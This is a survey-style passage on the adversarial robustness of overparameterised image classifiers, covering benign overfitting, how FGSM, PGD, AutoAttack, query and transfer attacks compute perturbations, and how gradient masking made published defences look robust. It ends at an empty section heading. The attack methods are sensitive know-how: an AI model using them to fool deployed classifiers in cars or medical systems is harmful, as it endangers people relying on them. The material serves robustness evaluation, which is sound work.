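# Adversarial Robustness of Overparameterised Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Use

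## Overparameterised networks, adversarial perturbations and the safety concern

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which set how strongly each unit responds to the units that feed it. Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them in small steps, usually by stochastic gradient descent, until the network gives the right answers on a set of labelled examples. A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit those examples exactly. An exact fit is called interpolation, and it means the network reproduces every training label, including any incorrect ones.

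People use overparameterised networks because they predict well on new inputs. But these networks also fail when someone deliberately makes a small change to an input, sometimes one too small for the eye to notice. This hardly matters in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but a wrong output in a car, an aircraft or a hospital can injure someone. Researchers have argued for years about whether the extra parameters make the problem worse or better.

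### Fitting everything and still predicting well

For most of the field's history, statisticians treated a perfect fit to the training data as a bad sign. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns in the data (underfitting), and one with too many also fits chance patterns in the sample (overfitting). Error on new data should therefore fall and then rise as the model grows, in a U-shaped curve. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's statement that a model with zero training error is "overfit to the training data and ...".

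The rule of thumb rested on theorems that bound the gap between a model's error on its training set and its error on new data. These bounds are useful only when the class of models has limited capacity, meaning roughly a limited ability to fit arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why such bounds cannot guarantee a small gap when a model interpolates noisy data. Suppose that even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of new cases because the labels are noisy. An interpolating model has zero training error but still errs on at least q of new cases, so the gap is at least q however much data one collects.

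In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network had 1,649,402 parameters for 50,000 training photographs, or about 33 per photograph. Without data augmentation and weight decay, two common guards against overfitting, it reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. When they replaced the labels with random ones and trained the same network again, it still reached 100% on the training set but scored 9.78% on the test set, about the same as guessing. The network therefore had enough capacity to memorise random labels, yet it became a good predictor when trained on real ones. Because training accuracy was perfect in both cases, it could not be used to tell the good predictor from the useless one.

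Belkin and colleagues proposed that the U is only the left half of the full error curve. In one experiment, they froze the first layer of a two-layer network at random values and fitted only the N output weights to 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. As N grew, test error traced the U and peaked at N = 10,000, the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough freedom to fit the data. The model's predictions were worthless at that point, but as N increased further the error fell below the bottom of the U, a pattern called double descent. They suggest that at the threshold the fitted curve must bend sharply to pass through every point, whereas a larger model has many exact fits available and the fitting procedure picks the one with the smallest coefficients. With ten data points on a line, a model with 40 random features needed coefficients of total size 695, while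 one with 4,000 features needed only 159 and produced a visibly smoother curve.

Double descent does not always occur as networks grow. Nakkiran and colleagues found it across many tasks and architectures, and over training time as well as model size, but it became more pronounced with more label noise, according to the summary in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models and vision transformers, possibly because early stopping and similar practices smooth out the peak. Whether a network is overparameterised also depends on its training set as well as its size. Belkin and colleagues' rough rule of one parameter per training example per class puts the threshold for ImageNet, with its million photographs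 and thousand classes, at about a billion parameters, but Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller network to fit 95.20% of ImageNet's labels after randomising them.

How can a model swallow wrong labels and not suffer for it? Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, answered this exactly for a simple case, a linear model with more parameters than examples, fitted by the smallest coefficients that interpolate. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along its principal directions. After setting aside the k most important directions, define an effective number of remaining ones:

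Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If m equal variances remain, Rₖ is m. For n examples and a suitable cut-off k, label noise adds an error proportional to k/n + n/Rₖ. The first term is the usual error from estimating k coefficients. The second is small when the noise in n labels can spread over far more than n unimportant directions. Overfitting is therefore benign when k is much smaller than n, Rₖ is much larger than n, and the total variance is small relative to n.

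The error that Bartlett and colleagues bound is an average over inputs, in which each squared coefficient error is weighted by the variance λ in its direction. Coefficient errors along a direction in which the data barely vary therefore add almost nothing to this average. But an attacker can perturb the input along exactly such a direction, which changes the prediction error by the length of the perturbation times the coefficient error, regardless of λ.

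Overfitting is also not always benign, even on average. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting from tempered overfitting, where the predictor is roughly right everywhere but clearly worse for fitting the noise, and from catastrophic overfitting, where it fits the training data exactly but is wrong nearly everywhere else. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), which of these occurs can depend on the norm that the fitting procedure minimises and on whether the data are Gaussian.

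Researchers disagree more about whether any of this is mysterious. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that it is not. In Wilson's example, a polynomial of order 150 behaves the same way if the fitting procedure penalises high-order terms more than low ones: it can fit pure noise perfectly, yet draws a reasonable curve through structured data. Wilson also cites an old theorem for an error measure between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − α, true error is at most training error plus √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/α) / 2n], where P(h) is a weight given to the model h before seeing the data. Large models can have a low bound if they compress to a small file. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to this kind of explanation, arguing that no theorem ties the simplicity of an individual model to good prediction. Wilson's inequality is a theorem, but it holds for any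 choice of weights and is informative only if the weights happen to favour the model that training finds. It is still fair to ask why this should happen with real data. For safety, it matters more that both sides are explaining average error.

### Perturbations, budgets and safe radii

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, chosen by an attacker so that the model errs on x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The two norms permit different changes. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1 after scaling. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 lets the attacker shift every value by 0.03, a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.66. An ℓ2 budget of that size would allow the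 same change, but it would also let the attacker move one value from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specific attack and perturbation budget, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless both the attack and the budget are stated.

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point that the model classifies differently. Computing it exactly is usually hopeless for a large network, but a lower bound follows from the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of input change. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Let g(x) be the score gap (some authors say "output margin"), the score of the correct class minus the best of the others, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of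 g. Then

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖ > 0 whenever ‖δ‖ < g(x)/L.

No perturbation shorter than g(x)/L can change the answer. If the gap g(x) is 2 and the Lipschitz constant L is 10, the input is safe out to a radius of 0.2. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave the first guarantees of this kind for individual inputs in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. The radius depends only on the ratio of g to L. Doubling every score doubles both and leaves every decision unchanged, so a Lipschitz constant alone is uninformative about a classifier, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Price of Robustness*.

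### The discovery

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, attacked non-linear models. They followed the slope of the classifier's score downhill, staying within a maximum distance of the original input, and evaded both support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and neural networks. Their main test was malware in PDF files, where the attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

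Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same weakness in the deep image classifiers that were then transforming computer vision, and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They produced such examples for every network and every image they tried. After they altered several photographs that the network AlexNet had classified correctly, it labelled all of them as ostriches, although a person could not easily see the changes.

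Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST results are more informative than their ostrich examples. One small network misclassified only 1.64% of test digits. Perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero, while random noise about five times as large caused errors on 5% of them. Inputs that the network misclassifies therefore lie close to almost every ordinary input, but random noise rarely produces them. Szegedy and colleagues speculated that they might be distributed among ordinary inputs as the rational numbers are among the reals, dense everywhere but almost never drawn at random.

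### Why the weakness matters for safety

People adopt large networks for their clean accuracy, which is an average, but a safety argument has to address the worst input the system will meet. A high average guarantees very little about that input. The MNIST network classified more than 98% of test digits correctly, yet had almost no margin around them. Biggio and Roli describe two hypothetical classifiers, where the one with better clean accuracy performs worse once the attacker has a modest budget. Hein and Andriushchenko concluded early that this brittleness "calls into question their usage in safety-critical systems". Random noise rarely produces the inputs that cause these failures, so the concern is greatest where somebody has a reason to search for them or can tamper with what a sensor detects, such as a road sign.

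Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, also describe a large parameter space as one of the "main suspects", since a model flexible enough to fit every mislabelled example may end up with decision boundaries close to every input. Szegedy and colleagues' own results do not fit this explanation well. They also attacked a linear classifier that had fewer than 8,000 parameters for 60,000 digits and came nowhere near interpolating them (6.7% training error). Perturbations of 0.062 fooled it, practically the same size as those that fooled the network that fitted every training example. Perturbations also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data. When enlarged to 0.1, those made for one network fooled a second on 43% of digits, against 2.7% for random noise of that size. Overfitting to the quirks of one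 training set is unlikely to explain this transfer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, later attributed the problem to the networks' largely linear behaviour instead of overfitting. These findings do not rule out size as a contributing factor, but they show that a model can be fragile without being overparameterised.

Robustness is also hard to check. Inspecting a million parameters does not reveal where the margins are thin, and after interpolation the training score does not help either. The safe-radius inequality needs a value for L, and the easy way to get one is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. Szegedy and colleagues published such bounds for AlexNet's eight layers, and their product is roughly 790,000. With that value, even a score gap of 10 would guarantee a radius of only about 0.00001. The bound is probably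 very loose, and a large value does not prove that adversarial perturbations exist, but a safety engineer cannot use a guarantee that small. Tighter methods existed, but Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) write in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that they required strong assumptions about the network's structure and massive computation.

Findings conflict on whether size itself makes networks more or less robust. Gupta and colleagues trace the view that smaller networks are safer to a 1993 analysis by Fu and Chen, who reported that removing units made a network less sensitive to small input changes. Madry and colleagues found in 2018 that wider networks tended to be more robust. The theoretical results look equally divided. Von Berg and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the data, that a classifier with about as many parameters as training examples must have small margins on average if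 it interpolates (fits its training data exactly). A stable exact fit therefore requires many more parameters, a result related to the "law of robustness". Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, prove for an idealised model of very wide networks that stopping training early gives the best achievable rate of robust error, while continuing to interpolation leaves the model vulnerable.

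These two theorems are compatible because they address different questions. Von Berg and colleagues assume an exact fit and ask how many parameters it needs, while Hou and colleagues assume an enormous width and ask whether to fit exactly at all. Much of the dispute about "overparameterisation" confuses the two questions. The conflict between the experiments is harder to resolve this way, and Gupta and colleagues raise the possibility that some of the networks that looked robust had only faced attacks that did not work.

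## What the attacker can do and how perturbations are computed

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask that every proposed defence come with one, because without it no experiment could refute the claim that the defence works. They also see a use for simulated attacks in safety engineering, even when nobody has a motive to cause a failure. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a deliberate search may find it quickly.

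### Four choices

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose. The difference matters for safety because many errors are harmless. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that are classified as benign.

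An attacker may have white-box access, which includes the model's parameters, or black-box access, which at most allows submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, provided it is easy to replace and cannot be extracted by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by comparing the outputs with the expected ones. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

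Adversarial perturbations are test-time attacks, in which the attacker changes only the input to a trained network. Poisoning the training data, or planting a backdoor that a later trigger activates, requires access at an earlier stage and is a separate subject. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across such different threat models.

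Researchers usually write ℓ∞ budgets as fractions of 255, because an 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. Very large budgets make the test meaningless. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who may move each value by more than 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly except by luck. They mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which is possible only if the attack was weak.

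### The problem the attacker solves

Let f be the network, x an input with correct label y, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. An untargeted attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

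The last condition keeps every value within the range of a valid image. The attack raises the loss by changing the input while the parameters stay fixed, whereas training lowers it by changing the parameters. The attacker wants a wrong answer, but an answer is either right or wrong and so gives no gradient to follow, which is why the attacker works with the loss instead. For a targeted attack, the attacker minimises the loss computed with the chosen wrong label.

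In a different formulation, the attacker looks for the smallest δ that changes the classifier's answer, and the length of that δ is the margin. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that this problem is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, so attacks in practice use approximate searches. Any error a search finds is real, but the search can miss others, so finding none proves very little. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

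### A linear example

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b and picks one class if the score is positive and another if it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of each input change times its weight. An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change each input value separately by up to ε. The attacker does best by moving every value by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, so that all the changes push the score the same way. For n inputs with weights of average magnitude m, the total shift is εmn.

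Suppose there are 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 photograph, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255. Each input contributes only about 0.0003 to the shift, but the total is

(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

Now replace the attacker with random noise that moves every value by the same 8/255 but picks each direction by tossing a coin. Most of the contributions cancel. The typical (root-mean-square) shift grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

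(8/255) × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017.

The attacker's shift is larger by a factor of √3,072, or about 55, although the two perturbations have the same size in both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm. Random noise would produce a shift even a tenth as large in the same direction less than once in fifty million draws. This helps explain why random noise rarely produced the errors that Szegedy and colleagues found by searching. The factor grows with resolution, reaching about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values.

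The safe-radius formula g(x)/L is exact here, except that it ignores the limits on pixel values. In the ℓ∞ norm, L is the sum of the absolute weights, 30.72, so an input with a score of 0.5 has a safe radius of about 0.016, or roughly 4/255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change its label.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to show that adversarial examples do not require a complicated model. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% after the worst perturbation with ε = 0.25.

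### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear, but one can approximate its loss near a given input by a linear function whose weights are the components of the gradient. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the best perturbation for the linear case to this approximation:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)).

The attacker runs the network on x and computes the loss. Backpropagation, which training uses to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, then gives the derivative with respect to each input value. The attacker keeps only the signs of these derivatives, moves each input value by ε in the direction of its sign, and clips any value that has left the valid range. The attack requires one forward and one backward pass through the network.

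The fast gradient sign method is surprisingly effective given how little computation it needs. At ε = 0.25, it made a network of maxout units (units that output the largest of several linear functions) misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the network's wrong answers. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so a person can still read them after a change of that size. On CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%.

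Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as support for their linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation on piecewise linear networks by counting the linear pieces crossed by a line drawn from an input. Lines in the adversarial direction crossed significantly more pieces than lines in a random direction, which, according to the paper, falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result does rule out the simplest version, in which an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on the same linear piece. But a function can pass through many short pieces whose slopes barely differ and still rise almost in a straight line, so the number of pieces does not determine how good the linear approximation is. The square-root argument still explains why a directed change does so much more than a random one. How far it explains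 a particular network depends on how much the loss curves within the perturbation budget, and attacks that take several steps do better because the loss does curve.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient sign step with a smaller step size α, and recomputes the gradient each time:

1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every input value by α in the direction of its sign.
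3. Project the result back to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, and if necessary start again from another random point.

The method is called projected gradient descent because it increases the loss by descending on its negative. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. If a pixel starts at 0.500 and ε is 8/255, it may range from about 0.469 to 0.531. Suppose the random start puts it at 0.520 and the step size α is 2/255, or about 0.008. One upward step takes it to 0.528. A second would take it to 0.536, so the projection sets it back to 0.531, where it stays until the gradient changes sign. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker scales the whole perturbation down to length ε whenever it exceeds that length.

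Mądry and colleagues measured the benefit of extra attack steps on a CIFAR-10 network made robust by adversarial training, which means training on examples perturbed afresh against the current model. The network's clean accuracy was 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps. On their robust MNIST network, using more steps and restarts together lowered accuracy from 93.2% with 40 steps from one starting point to 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

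Following the gradient may not lead to the highest loss in the permitted region, because the loss has many separate local maxima. Mądry and colleagues investigated this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at perturbations nearly 90° apart, but their final losses were tightly concentrated, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find significantly higher maxima than PGD does. Their conjecture concerned the networks they had studied and may not hold for a network whose gradients are uninformative.

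### AutoAttack

Whoever runs PGD must also choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss. Poor choices produce a weak attack and make the network look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that removes these choices by using the same settings for every model. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

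Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. The step size starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves it if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search returns to the best point found. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD for 100 steps.

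The first version maximises cross-entropy, which has a weakness. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it drives the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow. The second version therefore uses a loss that such rescaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio. (Logits are the raw class scores before the network converts them to probabilities.) If z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, the loss is

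−(z_y − highest other score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Any factor common to the numerator and denominator of this loss cancels. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the loss and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. At the current point, it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and estimates the distance to it as the score gap divided by the size of the gap's gradient. This resembles the safe-radius formula but uses the slope at one point instead of the largest slope anywhere, so the estimate carries no guarantee. FAB then moves to the estimated boundary, biasing the step towards the original input to keep the perturbation small. Once the label changes, it moves a tenth of the way back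 towards the original and repeats the search from there. Croce and Hein point out that because FAB returns a distance, a single run gives the robust accuracy at every budget.

The last attack, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses no gradients. Its search starts from random vertical stripes one pixel wide. It then repeatedly picks a random square in the image and shifts each colour channel within it to either extreme of the budget, keeping the change only if the score gap shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search continues. Image networks typically begin with filters that look at small square patches, so a square affects the first layer more than any other shape with the same number of altered pixels. AutoAttack limits this search to 5,000 tries per image.

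Croce and Hein's results for the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released, with clean accuracy 87.14% and a budget of 8/255, show how the parts combine:

| Attack | Information used | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Gradients | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted logits ratio | Gradients | 44.28% |
| FAB, targeted | Gradients | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | Scores only | 53.10% |
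| All four together | | 44.04% |

On a network like this one, the combination adds little to the best single attack. It is most useful when one method fails badly and another does not. Plain PGD remains common because it takes much less computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks is only about one percentage point higher under 40-step PGD than under AutoAttack.

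### Attacks by query

An attacker without the parameters cannot run backpropagation, but can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and observing the change in the scores. Changing each of 3,072 input values in turn takes over 3,000 queries for a single gradient. Later score-based attacks need far fewer. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack on three ordinarily trained ImageNet networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. It failed on at most 0.3% of the images, and successful attacks took on average 197 queries for one network, 73 for another and 31 for the third. For the third network the median was one query, so the opening pattern of stripes was enough for at least half of the successes. The shape of the changes made a large difference. On the network that needed 73 queries on average, altering the same number of scattered pixels took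 339.

These attacks need the score of every class. If a system returns only its final answer, the attacker must use a decision-based attack, which has less information. An operator can also limit the number of queries or watch for sequences of nearly identical inputs, but neither precaution affects an attacker who never queries the system.

### Attacks by transfer

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation using full access to a substitute model, called the surrogate, and then submits the perturbed input to the target. This can work because perturbations carry over between separately trained networks, as Szegedy and colleagues found, but the perturbation that most damages the surrogate often transfers poorly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared over a hundred transfer attacks at a budget of 16/255, with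 ResNet-50, a widely used image network, as the surrogate. Repeating the gradient sign step ten times fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images but an older network, VGG-16, on only 36.5%. A single step fooled the surrogate on only 49.2% of images but VGG-16 on 54.6%. The repeated steps may exploit features of the surrogate that other networks do not share. Carrying momentum over from earlier steps raised the figure for VGG-16 to 57.9%, and also correcting each gradient with an average over nearby points raised it to 70.8%. This last method succeeded on only 31.9% of images against a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture.

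Attackers can use public models as surrogates for commercial ones. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) computed perturbations on freely available CLIP encoders, which convert images into a form comparable with text, and tried them on leading multimodal language models. The success rates depended heavily on how strictly the experimenters defined success, and many fell close to zero at the strictest thresholds. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) adds that such transfer attacks, like known black-box attacks in general, carry no guarantee of success. Withstanding one is therefore only weak evidence that a system is robust.

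In December 2025, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa reported in *Defense That Attacks* that adversarially trained (robust) networks make better surrogates than ordinarily trained ones, even though perturbations that fool them are harder to find. They took 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and a robust version, and used four small ones as surrogates against eight larger ones on 2,000 ImageNet images. Perturbations from ordinary surrogates left ordinary targets with an average accuracy of 32.88% and robust targets with 48.09%, compared with 26.58% and 13.16% for perturbations from robust surrogates. They attribute this to adversarial training making networks rely on an object's shape and parts rather than fine texture, so that a perturbation disrupting those features works on any network that uses them.

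The size of this effect should be treated with caution, because Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks against a budget of 2/255 but attacked them at 16/255. Direct PGD attacks at 5/255 already reduced every network's accuracy to below 13%, so the networks had little robustness left at 16/255. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object to the 16/255 budget more generally, because a change that large can damage the image enough to confuse many models even if they share no particular weakness. They recommend 4/255, and found that perturbations still transferred between defences of the same type at that budget. Targeted transfer almost never worked, however, so an attacker who needs one specific error is much worse off.

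Two older results support the basic finding. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the advantage of mildly robust surrogates to a trade-off between how smooth the surrogate is and how closely its gradients match the target's. The same pattern appears in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 experiments, where the attack budget equalled the training budget. Their robust CIFAR-10 network kept 86.0% accuracy, just below its clean accuracy, under PGD perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained copy, but 64.2% under those computed on a separately trained robust copy. A defender who publishes a robust model, or uses a standard recipe that others can repeat, therefore gives attackers a better surrogate than an ordinary model would be.

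### What the norm ball leaves out

All these methods search within a norm ball, the set of inputs no further than ε from the original. Many changes outside this ball leave an object recognisable. Brightening a photograph by a tenth of the full pixel range is more than three times an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Rotating a picture slightly, or shifting it by one pixel, can change the values along a sharp edge by almost the whole range, and a small printed patch may do the same to the pixels it covers. The ball can also contain changes that it should exclude. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some perturbed images no longer fit their original labels. These methods also assume that the attacker can edit the digital input directly, which someone standing beside a road with a sticker cannot do.

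Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited" but still recommend working with it. Unlike "changes a person would not notice", it is precise enough for two laboratories to test the same claim and for a mathematician to try to prove it. Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks, although a model that withstands the small changes may not withstand the realistic attacks. The argument is convincing for attackers who have at least as much freedom as the norm ball allows, such as those who upload an image file to a diagnostic service. It is weaker for a camera on a vehicle, where the attacker can make changes much larger than ε but cannot control individual pixels, so neither threat model contains the other.

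## How measured robustness is checked, and defences that failed the check

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so a better attack could lower any published figure. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defender must show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Running several attacks tightens the bound if an input counts as robust only when every attack fails on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on half of the test images, but on opposite halves. Reporting the lower of the two accuracies would give 50%, but an attacker who uses both methods succeeds on every image.

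The bound has often been very far from the truth. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, blame careless evaluation for part of the slow progress on small perturbations, which they call a "toy" problem.

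### Gradient masking

PGD and most of AutoAttack follow the gradient of the loss. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial perturbations exist but the gradient does not lead to them. For example, rounding a network's scores to the nearest thousandth changes almost no decisions, but a tiny change in the input now usually leaves the scores unchanged, so the gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust. An attacker can get past this by comparing the scores at two inputs far enough apart for the rounded scores to differ, or by removing the rounding step.

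Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found a published defence that did almost this by accident. Its last step computed log(exp(y)), which is mathematically equal to y but made the gradients numerically unstable. When they removed that step, the defence failed.

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence's design can mask gradients, and how an attacker can get around each. If one step has no usable derivative, the attacker runs the defence unchanged in the forward direction but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a filter that barely alters the image, the approximation can be the identity function. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over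 transformation (EOT). If a long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker can sometimes change variables and search only among inputs that the chain leaves unchanged. Masking can also appear without such an obvious cause. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable networks.

Some results suggest that an attack was too weak to measure robustness. Examples are a single gradient step beating many steps, an attack without access to the parameters beating one with access, and random search finding errors that a gradient attack missed. Another is accuracy above zero under an unlimited budget, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read ballots, one network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with an unlimited budget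 (255/255), which shows that the attack had failed.

### Purification and randomness: the 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially under the threat model in each defence's original paper.

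PixelDefend, one of the broken defences, purified each input before classifying it. It used a generative model, trained to estimate how probable an image is, to move the input towards a more probable image nearby. The designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255 and thought it impractical to compute gradients through the purifier. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 9%. Defense-GAN, which replaces the input with the closest image that a generator can produce, was more robust, though the attack still succeeded on 45% of MNIST digits. Athalye and colleagues also found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect purifier would leave unchanged.

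More recent purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The defence adds enough random noise to the input to obscure a small perturbation, then runs the model to recover a clean image. The noise makes the gradient random, and the denoising steps form a long chain that the gradient must pass through. Athalye and colleagues identified both as causes of masking. An evaluator therefore has to average over many draws of the noise and get a usable gradient through the whole chain. A high score under ordinary PGD is very weak evidence that such a defence is robust.

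Another 2018 defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 32.8%, and they called an attack that considered more of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in ten out of ten trials.

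Adding a defence to adversarial training could also reduce robustness. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, and its designers reported 80% robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. In their own tests, perturbations transferred from another network had reduced accuracy to 67%, further than their white-box attack did, which was a warning sign. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute either paper's claims.

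### Adaptive attacks that did not adapt: the 2020 defences

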